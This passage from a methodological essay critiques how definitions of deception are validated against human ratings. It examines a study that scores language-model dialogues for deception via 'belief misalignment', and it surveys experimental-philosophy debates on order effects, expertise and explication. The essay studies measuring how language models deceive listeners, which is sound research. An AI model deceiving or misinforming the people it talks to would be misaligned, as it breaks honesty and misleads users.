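Comparing 0.788 with the 0.70 from the earlier house sale would also be a mistake. If each 2025 dialogue's score is an average from 20 people, it contains much less noise than a single rating. For example, if one rater's reliability is 0.60, a definition that correlates at 0.70 with single ratings would correlate at about 0.89 with averages of 20.

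Belief misalignment leads "deceptive regret" by 0.05. If the 60 dialogues are the unit of analysis, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 0.67 to 0.87 for belief misalignment and from 0.60 to 0.84 for "deceptive regret". Because both measures apply to the same dialogues, the formula for comparing rival definitions gives a sharper test, but it requires the correlation between the two measures, which the paper doesn't report. The lead would be significant at the 5% level only if that correlation were above about 0.95, which is unlikely unless nearly all belief changes were in the same direction.

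The lead over the falsehood count is more convincing. With a gap of 0.18, the same formula gives a p-value of about 0.02 or lower whatever the correlation between the measures. But the falsehood count may also reflect the speaker's intention. According to the appendix, the language model had to say whether each message gave "deliberately false information".

The paper claims that belief misalignment had the highest correlation in all environments. The project's web page (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, *Evaluating and Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models*) makes the same claim for "all four tasks". But the paper's table gives only one correlation per measure, pooled over the 60 dialogues. Separate figures for each task would be imprecise anyway. With 15 dialogues, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.79 runs from about 0.46 to 0.93.

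Pooling can't explain the whole correlation, though. The paper gives the mean and standard deviation of belief misalignment for each task over the full set of about 24,000 dialogues. By these figures, differences between tasks account for only about 8% of the variance. If the 60 rated dialogues are similar, a measure unrelated to the ratings within every task could have a pooled correlation of at most about 0.29, the square root of that share. But pooling could easily create or hide a gap of 0.05 between two measures.

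**Rescaled scores.** The researchers convert all the measures to a scale from 0 to 1. Raw misalignment in the house sale generally runs from −1 to 0.5, so if the conversion is linear, a conversation that left the listener's beliefs no better or worse would score 0.67. The average for the house sale is 0.42, which would mean that buyers usually ended up closer to the truth. The conversion would change the correlation with the ratings only if the researchers converted each task separately, and the paper doesn't say whether they did.

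**Agreement among the raters.** In the appendix, the researchers acknowledge that people may interpret deception differently and that long dialogues may make ratings noisier, but they give no figure for agreement. The abstract of a version listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, *Deception in Dialogue*, repeats the claim about human judgement but gives no agreement figure either. The correlation of 0.788 could occur whether the raters agreed strongly or barely at all. If all 20 people rated every dialogue, it requires their average ratings to have a reliability of at least about 0.62. By the Spearman-Brown formula, that is possible even if one rater's reliability is only 0.08.

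### Checking the estimated beliefs by hand

Belief misalignment depends on what the listener believes, which a language model had to estimate from the conversation. The prompt in the appendix requires a single whole number, and in the worked examples every belief is either 0 or 1. Luca's prior of 0.5 therefore has to be recorded as 0 or 1. Sam's lie then gets a misalignment of 1 if the model writes 0, or 0 if it writes 1, so it can't get the exact answer of 0.45.

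Abdulhai and colleagues report the estimated beliefs for several example dialogues, which readers can compare with what the speakers said. In one example, a charity worker spends most of the conversation describing a planned community kitchen in Kenya. The table lists the five facts and the donor's estimated beliefs about them at the start and end of the conversation.

| Statement about the charity | True? | Donor believes it at the start | Donor believes it at the end |
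|---|---|---|---|
| It is new and has high administrative costs | No | No | Yes |
| It has a team of employees and volunteers | No | Yes | Yes |
| It has raised $50,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its next project is a community kitchen | Yes | Yes | No |
| It has already helped 100 children | No | Yes | Yes |

The donor's errors rise from two to four, and dividing the increase by eight updates gives the reported misalignment of 0.25. The researchers say the worker deceived the donor by omission, for example by leading the donor to believe that the charity had already helped 100 children. But according to the estimates, the donor already believed this before the conversation, so this belief adds nothing to the score.

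The whole score comes from the other two changes. The donor supposedly stops believing in the kitchen, which the worker mentioned in six of seven messages, and starts believing that costs are high, which the worker never mentioned. The score matches the researchers' view that the worker was deceptive, but only because it counts these two changes, which the worker's messages could not plausibly have caused.

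The nutrition example, in which the advice to keep eating carbohydrates counts as misleading, has a similar problem. The patient starts with correct beliefs about all five methods of boosting energy. The nutritionist's first reply is only about protein, yet the language model's estimate of the patient's beliefs changes to "yes" for protein and "no" for everything else, which exactly matches the methods the patient would *like* to use. At the end, the patient decides only to eat more protein, and the estimate for exercise changes to "no", although the nutritionist recommended exercise and the patient accepted that it had benefits. The model seems to have estimated what the patient wanted instead of what the patient believed. Exercise accounts for half of the final score of 0.33.

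These examples may not be among the 60 that people rated, and two mistakes don't show how common such errors are. A researcher could find out by asking people to read a sample of the dialogues and report what the listener believed before and after each message. The error rate also matters for training, because the same study uses belief misalignment as a reward.

The formula also divides the change in beliefs by the number of messages, so if Sam makes his false claim and then adds nine remarks about the weather, his misalignment falls from 0.45 to 0.045. Raters might well say that he deceived Luca just as much. Comparing their ratings of a short conversation and a matching long one would test this, but the study's random sample of dialogues wasn't designed for that comparison.

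### A checklist for published tests

The first few questions below need only the paper's formula and description of the method. The later ones need its results.

| Question | Intention (2015) | Regret (2024) | Belief misalignment (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the printed formula give the intended answer in a case worked by hand? | Yes | No, the sign is reversed | Yes, but some estimated beliefs are implausible |
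| Where do the values of the variables come from? | The story and assumptions about Hank's wishes | The researchers' formal model | A language model's guesses |
| Do the cases include ones chosen to separate the definition from its closest rival? | No, there is no loop track | No, the cases are random | No, the cases are a sample |
| Does the paper give the exact question? | Yes | No, only the scale | No, only the scale |
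| How many cases did people judge? | 11 | About 500 per situation | 60 |
| How many people judged each case? | Up to 100 | Apparently one | Up to 20 |
| How far did the raters agree with each other? | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| How many numbers could the researchers adjust? | Nine | Not reported | None reported |
| Did they test the fitted version on held-back cases? | None reported | None reported | Not applicable |
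| Did they compare the definition with a simple rule? | Yes, lives saved and lost | No | Yes, counting false statements |
| Are there separate correlations for each topic or question? | No | Yes | No |
| Does the main correlation have a confidence interval? | No | No | No |

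## Objections to testing definitions by judgements about cases

Suppose that 90 of 100 raters say that Sam didn't deceive Luca in the honest mistake, where Sam trusts a faulty floor plan. Belief misalignment counts the mistake as deception, so the ratings seem to refute it. The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If the definition is correct, Sam deceives Luca.
2. Ordinary speakers judge that he doesn't.
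3. Ordinary speakers judge cases like this one reliably.
4. So Sam doesn't deceive Luca, and the definition is wrong.

Philosophers call this way of arguing the method of cases. Machery (2017) illustrates it in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* with Edmund Gettier's attack on the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. A person who glances at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time has a justified true belief about the time. Most philosophers say she doesn't know the time, and conclude that the theory is false.

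The first premise depends only on the definition and the formal model. Critics who point to unstable or unusual judgements dispute the premise about reliability. Defenders of expertise would have the argument refer to trained judges instead of ordinary speakers, and others think it should not mention anyone's judgement.

### Judgements that vary with culture, order and framing

If people's answers depend on which story they read beforehand, some of the answers must be wrong, because the order of the stories has nothing to do with whether Sam deceived Luca. *The instability of philosophical intuitions* (Swain, Alexander and Weinberg, 2008) reported such an effect for a story about knowledge. A falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that his estimates of the temperature are always right, but he doesn't know this. He comes to believe, correctly, that it is 71 degrees in his room. Participants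 rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that he knows the temperature. The average was 2.8 when they read the story first, 2.4 when they read it just after a clear case of knowledge, and 3.2 when they read it just after a story about a man who guesses a coin toss.

Two well-known studies reported differences between cultures. In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich found that people from different cultural backgrounds disagreed about Gettier's cases and other stories about knowledge. In 2004, Machery and others tested a story about names, in which a man called Schmidt proved a famous theorem and Gödel stole the credit. John, a character in the story, has heard only that Gödel proved the theorem. Participants said whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about the man who proved the theorem or the man who took the credit. Most Asian participants chose the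 man who proved it, while Western participants were divided.

Framing effects come from the wording. In a study Knobe describes, participants read about a universe in which earlier events determine everything that happens. Most said nobody in it could be fully morally responsible for their actions. Other participants read about Bill, who lives in that universe and kills his wife and children, and most of them said he was fully responsible. Raters might similarly accept that nobody can deceive by accident, but say that Sam deceived Luca when Sam's honest mistake costs Luca his savings.

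Machery uses such findings to argue that the method of cases is unreliable. He accepts that the effects are rarely very large, but points out that they can combine. If 78% of raters would say that Sam didn't deceive Luca, and the order, wording and choice of country each lower that figure by 5 percentage points, it falls to 63%. Under the 70% rule in the sample plan, the case would no longer count against the definition.

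### What happened when researchers repeated the studies

The original evidence for the order effect was weak. Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, notes that the three main p-values were 0.043, 0.048 and 0.054, and that results like these seldom replicate. Adrian Ziółkowski repeated the study three times and found no significant effect. Three larger experiments followed in 2023. The table shows participants' average agreement that Charles knows the temperature, or the share who said he does.

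| Experiment | Read first | After clear knowledge | After clear ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, scale from 1 to 5 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 2023, same story and scale, 1,626 people | 3.61 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| 2023, same story, yes or no, 740 people | 39% | 41% | 57% |
| 2023, longer story, yes or no, 555 people | 61% | 65% | 68% |

The researchers lean towards treating the 57% as a false positive. But an earlier study with the same short story and a yes-or-no question found almost the same gap, with 55% after clear ignorance and 40% after clear knowledge, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. A third preliminary story, however, lowered the figure to 26% in the earlier study and raised it to 52% in the new one. The safest conclusion is that order has no general effect on answers about this story but might matter with yes-or-no questions, the kind recommended for Sam and Luca.

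Order does affect one much-studied moral judgement. People are more likely to say that diverting a runaway train is wrong if they have just read about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. Reading about the diversion first has little or no effect on judgements about the push. The effect also disappears when the footbridge story is followed by one about pushing three people out of the train's way, which leads to another person's death. Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann suggest that readers can't ignore the man's death in the footbridge story, because it is part of how the others survive, and that they then notice the comparable death on the side track.

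The same could happen with a matched pair. A rater who has just read the believed lie might pay more attention to what Sam knew in the honest mistake. Showing each rater only one half of a pair prevents this, but the other vignettes a rater reads could still have an effect. The plan has 400 raters read six vignettes each, and the researcher can check for such effects by analysing only each rater's first answer. That leaves about 33 answers for each of the 12 formal cases, so a 95% confidence interval for the difference between two halves of a pair would extend about 25 points either way. An interval that wide could confirm a large effect of Sam's belief, but not a small effect of wording.

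Other effects of factors outside the story have mostly failed to replicate. Knobe describes a study in which 57 people drank something sweet, neutral or bitter before making moral judgements, and those who drank the bitter liquid judged much more harshly. When other researchers repeated the study with 1,137 people, they found no such effect. An analysis of 51 studies of disgust and moral judgement found a small average effect, which disappeared after a correction for unpublished results.

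The largest replication project in experimental philosophy, led by Florian Cova, reran 40 studies and confirmed about three quarters of them. According to Knobe, 90% of the studies that changed something in the text replicated, while almost none of the situational effects that researchers have retested did. The two cases in a matched pair differ in their text, so a difference in how people judge them is the kind of finding that has replicated more often.

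A failed replication can also be mistaken. In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, Stich and Machery (2021) give the example of a study of attitudes to love and reference that the project failed to replicate. Later work attributed this failure to too small a sample. Stich and Machery also argue that studies were chosen unevenly for replication. The studies of group differences that failed to replicate came from only two provocative papers, and as far as they knew, nobody had tried to replicate the cross-cultural or developmental studies that Knobe cited for the opposite view.

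### How much groups differ

Most of the cultural differences reported in 2001 have not held up. The difference in judgements about names has, but it is smaller than first reported. When Knobe pooled the answers from all the stories researchers had used, 56% of answers in Western samples and 45% in Asian samples treated a name as referring to the person it was originally attached to, even if the speaker's beliefs about that person were false. Some stories showed no significant difference, and others showed one in the opposite direction. Most of the disagreement was between people within the same culture.

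He found the same pattern elsewhere. In a large international study, researchers asked participants whether people in a fully determined universe could have free will. Of the participants, 47% said yes and 53% said no, with no significant difference between world regions. Another study tested 14 philosophical cases in which researchers had suspected a gender difference, and only one case showed a difference.

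The dispute over these findings is partly about what to count. Knobe's *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (2019) listed 30 studies in which a pattern found in one group also appeared in others. Stich and Machery accused him of cherry-picking and replied with 100 studies that reported differences. Those studies had more than 40 million participants, though nearly all came from one online survey. The differences they covered included personality and thinking style as well as culture, age and gender. Knobe's *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* answered that even these studies show surprisingly similar patterns despite the significant differences.

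Both descriptions can be true of the same data. Suppose that 92% of 400 raters in one country and 80% of 400 in another say that Sam deceived Luca with the believed lie. The difference is highly significant, yet the definition passes in both countries. When testing a definition, it matters most whether a difference changes the verdict, which a count of significant results doesn't show.

If the majority judgement differs between countries, the researcher has to find out why. People may be judging the same thing differently, or a translated word may not mean quite what "deceive" means. Machery builds a second argument on a similar choice, according to the review of *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He argues that if the groups really disagree, siding with one of them is dogmatic, and if they have different concepts, studying only one's own is parochial.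 A researcher can avoid the charge of parochialism by claiming only that the definition matches the concept of the people sampled. Most of the studies of lying and deceiving described earlier recruited mainly in the United States, so they don't support a wider claim. Researchers have begun to study other countries, and a 2025 volume on lying includes a chapter on cross-cultural studies, according to the contents listed by Bauer (2025) in *Hot Off The Press*.

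None of this evidence of stability covers framing. Knobe calls answers unstable only if they change when people read exactly the same words, and he accepts that people often answer inconsistently when the wording differs. Some framing effects appear in many cultures, so the inconsistency can be as widespread as the agreement. Changing only the answer options changed whether most people said that Jacob or Karen lied, so framing is a bigger problem for a study of deception than the weather in Charles's room or a bitter drink.

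Using several wordings shows how large the problem is. A researcher could also ask a separate group, "Can someone deceive another person by saying something he sincerely believes?" If 90% say no, but 60% say that Sam deceived Luca in the expensive version of his honest mistake, the majority judgement about the case conflicts with the principle most people accept. Adding raters would make the measurement of this conflict more precise, but wouldn't show whether to trust the principle or the judgement about the case.

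### Are the useful cases too strange?

The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that people judge hypothetical cases with the same ability they use in daily life to decide whether a neighbour knows something or a seller has deceived a buyer, and that they need no special faculty of intuition. An argument against the method of cases therefore casts doubt on everyday judgement too, and few critics want to say that people can't recognise deception when someone describes it to them.

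Cappelen, in *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, presses this point against Machery, who accepts that judgements about philosophical cases are ordinary judgements and that ordinary judgements are generally sound. Machery answers that philosophical cases have "disturbing characteristics". They describe unusual situations, separate features that normally go together, and include irrelevant details that sway the reader. People who judge everyday situations well may therefore judge these cases badly.

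Philosophers can't simply switch to everyday situations, because rival theories usually agree about those. According to LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2017), Machery argues that a case that distinguishes between the theories has to separate features that occur together in real life, which makes judgements about it unreliable. Judgements may therefore be least reliable about the cases that are most useful for choosing between definitions of deception.

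How serious this is depends on the case. Most variants of the Sam and Luca game have a familiar relative.

| Case | What it separates | Familiar relative |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Misinforming someone and knowing better | A passer-by gives wrong directions |
| Disbelieved lie | Lying and being believed | A child with chocolate on her face denies eating any |
| Misleading truth | Saying something true and informing someone | A person late for work blames a real traffic jam that didn't delay her |
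| Accidental truth | Saying what one thinks is false and saying what is false | Hard to find, because people rarely discover it |
| Lucky falsehood | Being deceived and losing by it | Friends lie to get someone to a surprise party |

Honest mistakes are the most useful test case for researchers, because the definitions disagree about them and they are familiar to everyone. Machery's tension is therefore weaker for deception than for many philosophical topics. It isn't complete even for knowledge, since Machery grants that judgements about the Gettier case don't seem to differ between groups, and some Gettier cases can happen in ordinary life, such as when someone reads the correct time from a stopped clock.

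Other cases, such as Sam's lie against his own interest and the chance discovery of the workshop, are strange in the ways Machery describes. The mixed strategies and long-settled markets in signalling games are even stranger, and a definition taken from work on those games may depend on them.

Rewriting can make some of the strange cases more ordinary. Luca could like the garden so much that he stops caring about the garage, which gives him the same payoff as the workshop without a coincidence. A surprise party has a similar structure but adds a kind motive, so using it would change more than how strange the case is. In the accidental truth case, Sam could say that the boiler has had its yearly service, thinking that it hasn't, when his wife has had it serviced without telling him.

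The researcher can then test whether strangeness matters. One group reads the version with the workshop, another reads the version with the garden, and both estimate how often such things happen. If 80% of each group say that Sam deceived Luca, the coincidence probably made no difference. If the figures are 80% for the garden and 50% for the workshop, the familiar version deserves more weight. This comparison is impossible for a case with no familiar version, so the researcher should exclude that case from any claim that the definition matches ordinary judgement.

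### Whether trained judges do better

Machery's evidence comes largely from people without philosophical training. In *X-Phi within its proper bounds*, Dixon (2024) describes the argument as inferring that philosophers' method is unreliable because non-philosophers' responses vary. According to the expertise defence, that inference fails. Nobody judges the methods of physics by asking laypeople about physics, and philosophers may likewise have better concepts, a better command of theory or more practice at keeping track of the details of a hypothetical case.

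Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested the defence in 2012 by giving philosophers and other people pairs of moral cases in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' answers at least as much as the other people's. Philosophers with doctorates who reported competence or specialisation in ethics were no less affected. Their follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), reached the conclusion stated in its title.

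The order also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers accepted. Of those who judged the diverted train before the push, 54% rated the two actions as morally equivalent, a smaller share than among those who judged the push first. Later, 62% of this group endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which says that causing harm as a means can be worse than causing it as a side effect. They appear to have adopted a general principle to fit judgements that the order had influenced.

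This is good evidence that training doesn't protect people from order effects, at least in familiar moral dilemmas, but it doesn't show that training is useless for everything else. Stich and Machery describe two studies by Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman, with 75 and 129 philosophers, in which the philosophers' judgements about knowledge differed dramatically from those of other academics. The other academics' answers gave no sign that general education explained the difference. The philosophers might be seeing something that others miss, or, as Starmans and Friedman suggest, their training might have created an echo chamber. We can't tell which explanation is correct from the difference in answers without some independent way to tell who is right.

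Asking Sam and Luca's raters to think carefully may reduce careless reading, but there is similarly little reason to expect it to produce a different and better set of judgements. People who do well on puzzles that tempt them into a quick wrong answer are more likely to agree with philosophers about Gettier cases. But Kneer and others tried to make people think harder about four well-known philosophical cases by forcing a delay, paying them, asking them to justify their answers or priming them to be analytical, and none of these methods changed the answers. Machery also argues that reflective judgements don't differ from the ones experiments record.

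If a definition is meant to capture the ordinary concept of deception, following the expertise defence and relying on experts' judgements would test the experts' concept instead. The defence is stronger when the definition is meant to match a specialist concept, but even then the researcher should vary the order of the stories.

### Arguments and bare ratings

Cappelen and another philosopher, Max Deutsch, reject the assumption behind the whole dispute, that philosophers treat intuitions as their evidence. Gettier gave a reason for saying that his character lacks knowledge, rather than relying on readers to share his intuition. The reason was that the belief is true because of facts the character knows nothing about. On this view, surveys that find disagreement about the case don't undermine his argument.

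On their view, speakers' judgements about Sam play no part in the argument. The case against belief misalignment would be that Sam didn't deceive Luca, because he believed what he said and didn't intend to mislead anybody. If that argument is good, it would be good whether 90 raters agreed with it or none did. And if 90 raters say "no" without giving reasons, a philosopher still has to defend that conclusion.

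One reply is that the reasons have to stop somewhere. Sam's sincerity shows that he didn't deceive Luca only if deceiving requires insincerity or an intention to mislead, and a supporter of belief misalignment denies that it does. Someone could defend this requirement as useful, for instance in assigning blame, but anyone who defends it as part of what "deceive" means will eventually appeal to how people apply the word.

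Whether the objection holds therefore depends on the claim being tested. Whether a definition matches the ordinary concept of deception is an empirical question about speakers, so their ratings are direct evidence, even if they give no reasons for them. But Cappelen and Deutsch are right that counting answers doesn't establish what deception really is, regardless of what people think.

Even for the empirical claim, a "no" may not show why the rater gave it. Two raters might both say that Sam didn't deceive Luca, one because Sam was sincere and the other because Luca should have checked. These raters would disagree about a lie that Luca could easily have checked. The text box in the question set helps to distinguish them, but the philosophers' shifting support for double effect suggests that people can come up with reasons after they have made a judgement.

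The researcher can test a stated reason by changing the fact it mentions. If many raters write that Luca should have checked, a new group can read a version in which he couldn't have. If 10% said "yes" to the original and 40% say "yes" to the new version, Luca's carelessness affected the judgement. If the figure stays at 10%, the explanation was probably an afterthought. Comparing the two versions can recover some of what ratings alone leave out, without relying on people's insight into their own thinking.

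Researchers can also watch people use a word instead of asking them to judge its use. Michael Devitt and Nicolas Porot did this for names and found a clear pattern of use, where judgements about reference had been divided. For deception, raters could write two sentences telling a friend what happened between Sam and Luca, and the researcher could count how many use "deceived", "tricked" or "misinformed". Some people will use none of these words, so the method needs more participants. Also, a person who doesn't write "deceived" hasn't denied that Sam deceived anyone. But the method avoids suggesting an answer in the question or limiting raters to a fixed set of answers.

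### Errors that everyone shares

Random order, several wordings, samples from several countries and familiar stories can reveal variation in judgements, but not a mistake that people make everywhere, whatever the order or wording. Knobe says that stability doesn't make judgements correct. If there is a single right answer about free will in a determined universe, about half of the people in every region have it wrong.

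People can discover an error they share if they have an independent way to check the answer. Suppose someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, the bat is a dollar dearer, and we want the price of the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Anyone can find this mistake because the arithmetic doesn't depend on what people find obvious.

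There is no comparable way to settle whether Sam deceived Luca, so the premise about reliability cannot be tested directly. The premise is easiest to defend when the conclusion is about the ordinary concept, because it is hard to see how most competent speakers could be wrong about whether their own word applies to a simple, familiar case whose facts they understand. It is much harder to defend when the case is strange, or when the conclusion is supposed to hold whatever speakers mean by "deceive".

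## Deciding what to change when the definition and the raters conflict

Suppose a researcher has varied the wording, checked that raters understood the facts and presented the honest mistake in eight different stories, and about 90% of raters still say that Sam didn't deceive Luca. Sam's mistake counts as deception under belief misalignment, but not under the intention-based definition by Ward and colleagues.

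Someone who proposed belief misalignment as a definition of deception can revise the definition, conclude that the raters are mistaken, claim less for the definition, or give it another name.

### Revising the definition

Revising the definition makes most sense when a matched pair shows which variable is missing from it, as the floor-plan pair did for Sam's belief. There is a good case for adding a clause about the speaker's belief if the drop in "yes" answers is similar in all eight stories and most raters also deny that a person can deceive someone by saying what he sincerely believes.

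A clause that corrects one verdict can make another wrong. Ward and colleagues expect people to say that the submarine whose honest report was garbled deceived nobody, and most raters in the invented data said that Sam's remark about the two cars did deceive Luca. The table shows how the verdicts change when the researcher adds different clauses to "belief misalignment is above zero".

| Added clause | Honest mistake | Misleading truth | Garbled message |
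|---|---|---|---|
| None | Deceives | Deceives | Deceives |
| The speaker doesn't believe what he says | Does not deceive | Does not deceive | Does not deceive |
| The speaker doesn't believe the false thing that the listener comes to believe | Does not deceive | Deceives | Deceives |
| The same, and he meant the listener to believe it | Does not deceive | Deceives | Does not deceive |

Only the last version, which is close to the traditional philosophical account, gives all three answers expected from ordinary judgement. But it is much harder to apply, because the researcher has to know what the speaker believed and wanted, and that is often impossible in a dialogue written by a language model.

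### Treating the ratings as mistaken

To reject the ratings, a researcher needs a reason other than their conflict with the definition, and raters can supply one. Suppose Sam makes an honest mistake and tells Luca something false. When Luca loses an afternoon as a result, 10% of raters say Sam deceived him, but when Luca loses his savings, 60% say so. A new group then judges both versions and says whether the size of the loss should matter. If most say it shouldn't, and change their answer about the savings from "yes" to "no", they have identified the original "yes" as an error.

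The researcher can try the same thing with the ordinary honest mistake. One group reads an argument for calling it deception, such as that Luca ends up as misinformed as if he had been lied to. Another group reads an argument against, which helps the researcher check whether people are changing their answers just to please them. If about 90% of both groups still say "no", it is hard to argue that the raters overlooked something.

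A theoretical argument can also count against ratings. In the 2022 study by Wiegmann and colleagues, raters counted most deceptive implicatures as lies, which the standard definition of lying rules out. The philosopher Andreas Stokke defends that definition using a case in which Rebecca asks Dennis whether he is going to a party, and Dennis, who is going, answers "I have to work". Stokke argues that Dennis hasn't lied, because he can convincingly deny having claimed that he wouldn't go. Wiegmann and colleagues reply that Dennis's answer would make no sense unless it meant "no". They suggest a broader definition based on what a speaker commits himself to, but accept that theory might sometimes override survey findings.

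Stokke's argument gives some reason to doubt the ratings because it starts from what Dennis could plausibly deny, which people can assess without first accepting the standard definition. I know of no comparable argument that Sam deceives Luca by sincerely misinforming him. Luca loses as much as he would have if Sam had lied, but raters can accept that and still say that Sam didn't deceive him.

### Narrowing the claim or changing the name

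In the 2025 study by Abdulhai and colleagues, the seller's instructions list the true features of the house, so the seller can rarely be honestly mistaken. The high correlation with human ratings therefore provides almost no evidence about honest mistakes. The study better supports the narrower claim that belief misalignment follows human judgement when the speaker knows the facts.

Narrowing the definition's scope works well if users can recognise the excluded cases in advance. It would work for a simulated sale in which the program gives the seller the facts, but not for a chatbot that answers customers' questions from memory. If such a chatbot misinforms 100 customers, 60 of them through honest errors, a company that counts every positive score as deception will report 100 deceptions, while raters would count 40. To correct the figure, the company would have to find out what the chatbot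 "knew" in each conversation.

The remaining option is to stop calling the measure a definition of deception. "Belief misalignment" is already a neutral name, but Abdulhai and colleagues also describe a lower score as a reduction in deception. A researcher who chose this option would report only that listeners' beliefs became more accurate.

Ratings can help the researcher choose a new name for the measure. They could ask a new group "Did Sam misinform Luca?" about both the believed lie and the honest mistake. If 90% say "yes" to each, the measure may fit the ordinary concept of misinforming someone, and the researcher can test this on the other cases.

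### Why a technical term can depart from ordinary use

All this assumes that ordinary judgement is the right standard. Scientists often replace an everyday concept with a more exact one, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the example of "planet". After astronomers discovered several objects similar to the known planets, the International Astronomical Union decided in 2006 that a planet must orbit the Sun, be nearly round and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto, and a survey in which 90% of people called Pluto a planet would not have refuted it.

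Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson’s Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, sets out Carnap's four requirements, using his example of replacing "warmer" with "temperature":

- **Similarity.** In most cases where one thing feels warmer than another, its temperature is higher.
- **Exactness.** Thermometers give the new concept explicit rules of use.
- **Fruitfulness.** The new concept appears in general laws, such as the law relating the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas.
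- **Simplicity.** The rules and the laws are simple.

Many commentators think Carnap cared most about fruitfulness. On that view, the honest mistake counts against belief misalignment only by showing that it is less similar to the ordinary concept of deception, and the other three requirements might outweigh that loss.

Belief misalignment is simple, and its formula is exact, although in practice a language model has to estimate the listener's beliefs. Its fruitfulness is less clear. By fruitfulness, Carnap meant that a concept should help people formulate many general laws, so being easy to calculate for thousands of dialogues is not enough. If misalignment reliably predicted how much money buyers lose, or how soon they stop trusting a seller, across many products and kinds of speaker, that would be evidence of fruitfulness. The intention-based definition needs three clauses and further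 definitions of belief and intention, so it would need similar evidence to justify its complexity.

Researchers who follow Carnap's method still have a reason to collect ratings, because they can't tell how similar a new concept is to the old one without knowing how people use the old one. In *X-Phi and Carnapian Explication*, Shepherd and Justus argue for this sort of reason that experiments on people's concepts complement explication. They also point out that Carnap's account covered only empirical and logical concepts. Deceiving is partly a moral concept, so a definition could support many general laws and still be unsuitable for deciding whom to blame.

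### What the word "deception" brings with it

In 1963, P. F. Strawson objected that explication can't solve philosophical problems about concepts used outside science. People use these concepts for many purposes, including arguing in court and judging someone's character, and a concept designed for science serves narrower purposes. He wrote that answering a question about the everyday concept by defining a scientific one is "to change the subject".

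Pinder illustrates the objection with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. They may wonder whether the plate is really warm, really cold or neither. They can measure the plate's temperature with a thermometer, but that doesn't answer their question or explain why it seemed puzzling.

A score of +0.45 measures how far Luca's belief moved from the truth. If he asks whether Sam deceived him, he probably also wants to know whether he can blame Sam or trust him again, which the score doesn't measure. Carson appeals to similar moral uses of the everyday concept of lying in arguing against revising it.

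Carnap compared everyday language to a pocketknife and scientific language to specialised cutting tools. He argued that nobody criticises a bacteriologist for using a microtome, which cuts very thin slices, instead of learning to use a pocketknife properly. Patrick Maher replies that the bacteriologist's problem was not about the pocketknife, whereas Strawson was concerned with people who want to understand the everyday concept itself.

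Both points seem right, and together they suggest that whether a technical measure is appropriate depends on its use. An engineer who wants customers to end a conversation with accurate beliefs can use belief misalignment without defining deception. But a newspaper that reports how often a chatbot "deceives" its customers is using the everyday word, so readers may assume that the chatbot knew better or that its maker did something wrong.

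A researcher could measure how much the word "deceived" affects readers' judgements. One group reads that a chatbot deceived a quarter of its customers, and another reads that it left a quarter of them with less accurate beliefs. Both groups say whether the chatbot knew the truth and whether its maker deserves a fine. If 70% of the first group and 30% of the second support a fine, the word has led readers to assign blame that the measurements don't justify.

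Pinder also distinguishes replacing the old concept from introducing a new one beside it. Strawson's charge of changing the subject applies to full replacement. A researcher can avoid it by reporting belief misalignment alongside the share of cases that raters call deceiving, and explaining where the two differ. Strawson thought that when a new concept clarifies an old one, most of the clarification comes from explaining how they are related. For deception, the matched pairs provide much of that explanation.

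### Reflective equilibrium

Some philosophers would treat neither the definition nor the ratings as final. In the method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, people adjust both their principles and their judgements about cases until everything they accept is consistent. They may give up a judgement to keep a good principle, or revise a principle to keep a firm judgement.

In the honest mistake, Sam moves Luca's belief away from the truth. Nobody disputes that, so these two claims can't both be right:

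- Sam deceives Luca whenever he moves Luca's belief away from the truth.
- Sam doesn't deceive Luca in the honest mistake.

A lawyer who mainly uses "deceive" to assign blame would probably keep the raters' judgement and revise the definition. A biologist who already accepts that fireflies deceive without intending to might keep the definition and explain the ratings as judgements about blame. Both could end up with consistent beliefs, so the researcher can't decide which claim to give up on consistency alone.

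It does help to show what each choice requires. The biologist now has to say that a passer-by who sincerely gives a tourist wrong directions deceives the tourist, and that the submarine deceives the crew that receives its garbled report. If she won't accept those results, she has to revise the principle after all. The lawyer has to find a clause that excludes honest mistakes without also excluding the misleading truth.

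The advice from reflective equilibrium becomes more definite if the researcher decides in advance what to change when the definition and the raters conflict. That decision depends on the definition's purpose, which reflective equilibrium doesn't supply. Suppose at least 70% of raters reject the definition's verdict in most versions of a familiar story. The plan might require revising the definition if it is meant to support accusations, or renaming it if it is meant only to track the accuracy of listeners' beliefs.

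### What courts do with ordinary opinion

Judges face a similar choice when the law requires them to decide what a "reasonable person" would have done or understood. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) describes a case about a Pepsi advertisement that seemed to offer a fighter jet for points. The judge ruled that no reasonable person would have taken it as an offer, relying largely on her own sense of how people would see it. Ward and colleagues made the same kind of prediction about the submarine.

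Arbel argues that once judges can find out what ordinary people think, departing from that view becomes "a choice to be justified, not a fact to be assumed". A court may still make that choice. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, Judge Learned Hand held that common practice is strong evidence of reasonable care but never settles the question. He wrote that some precautions are so important that a defendant who omits them isn't excused even if everyone else omits them too.

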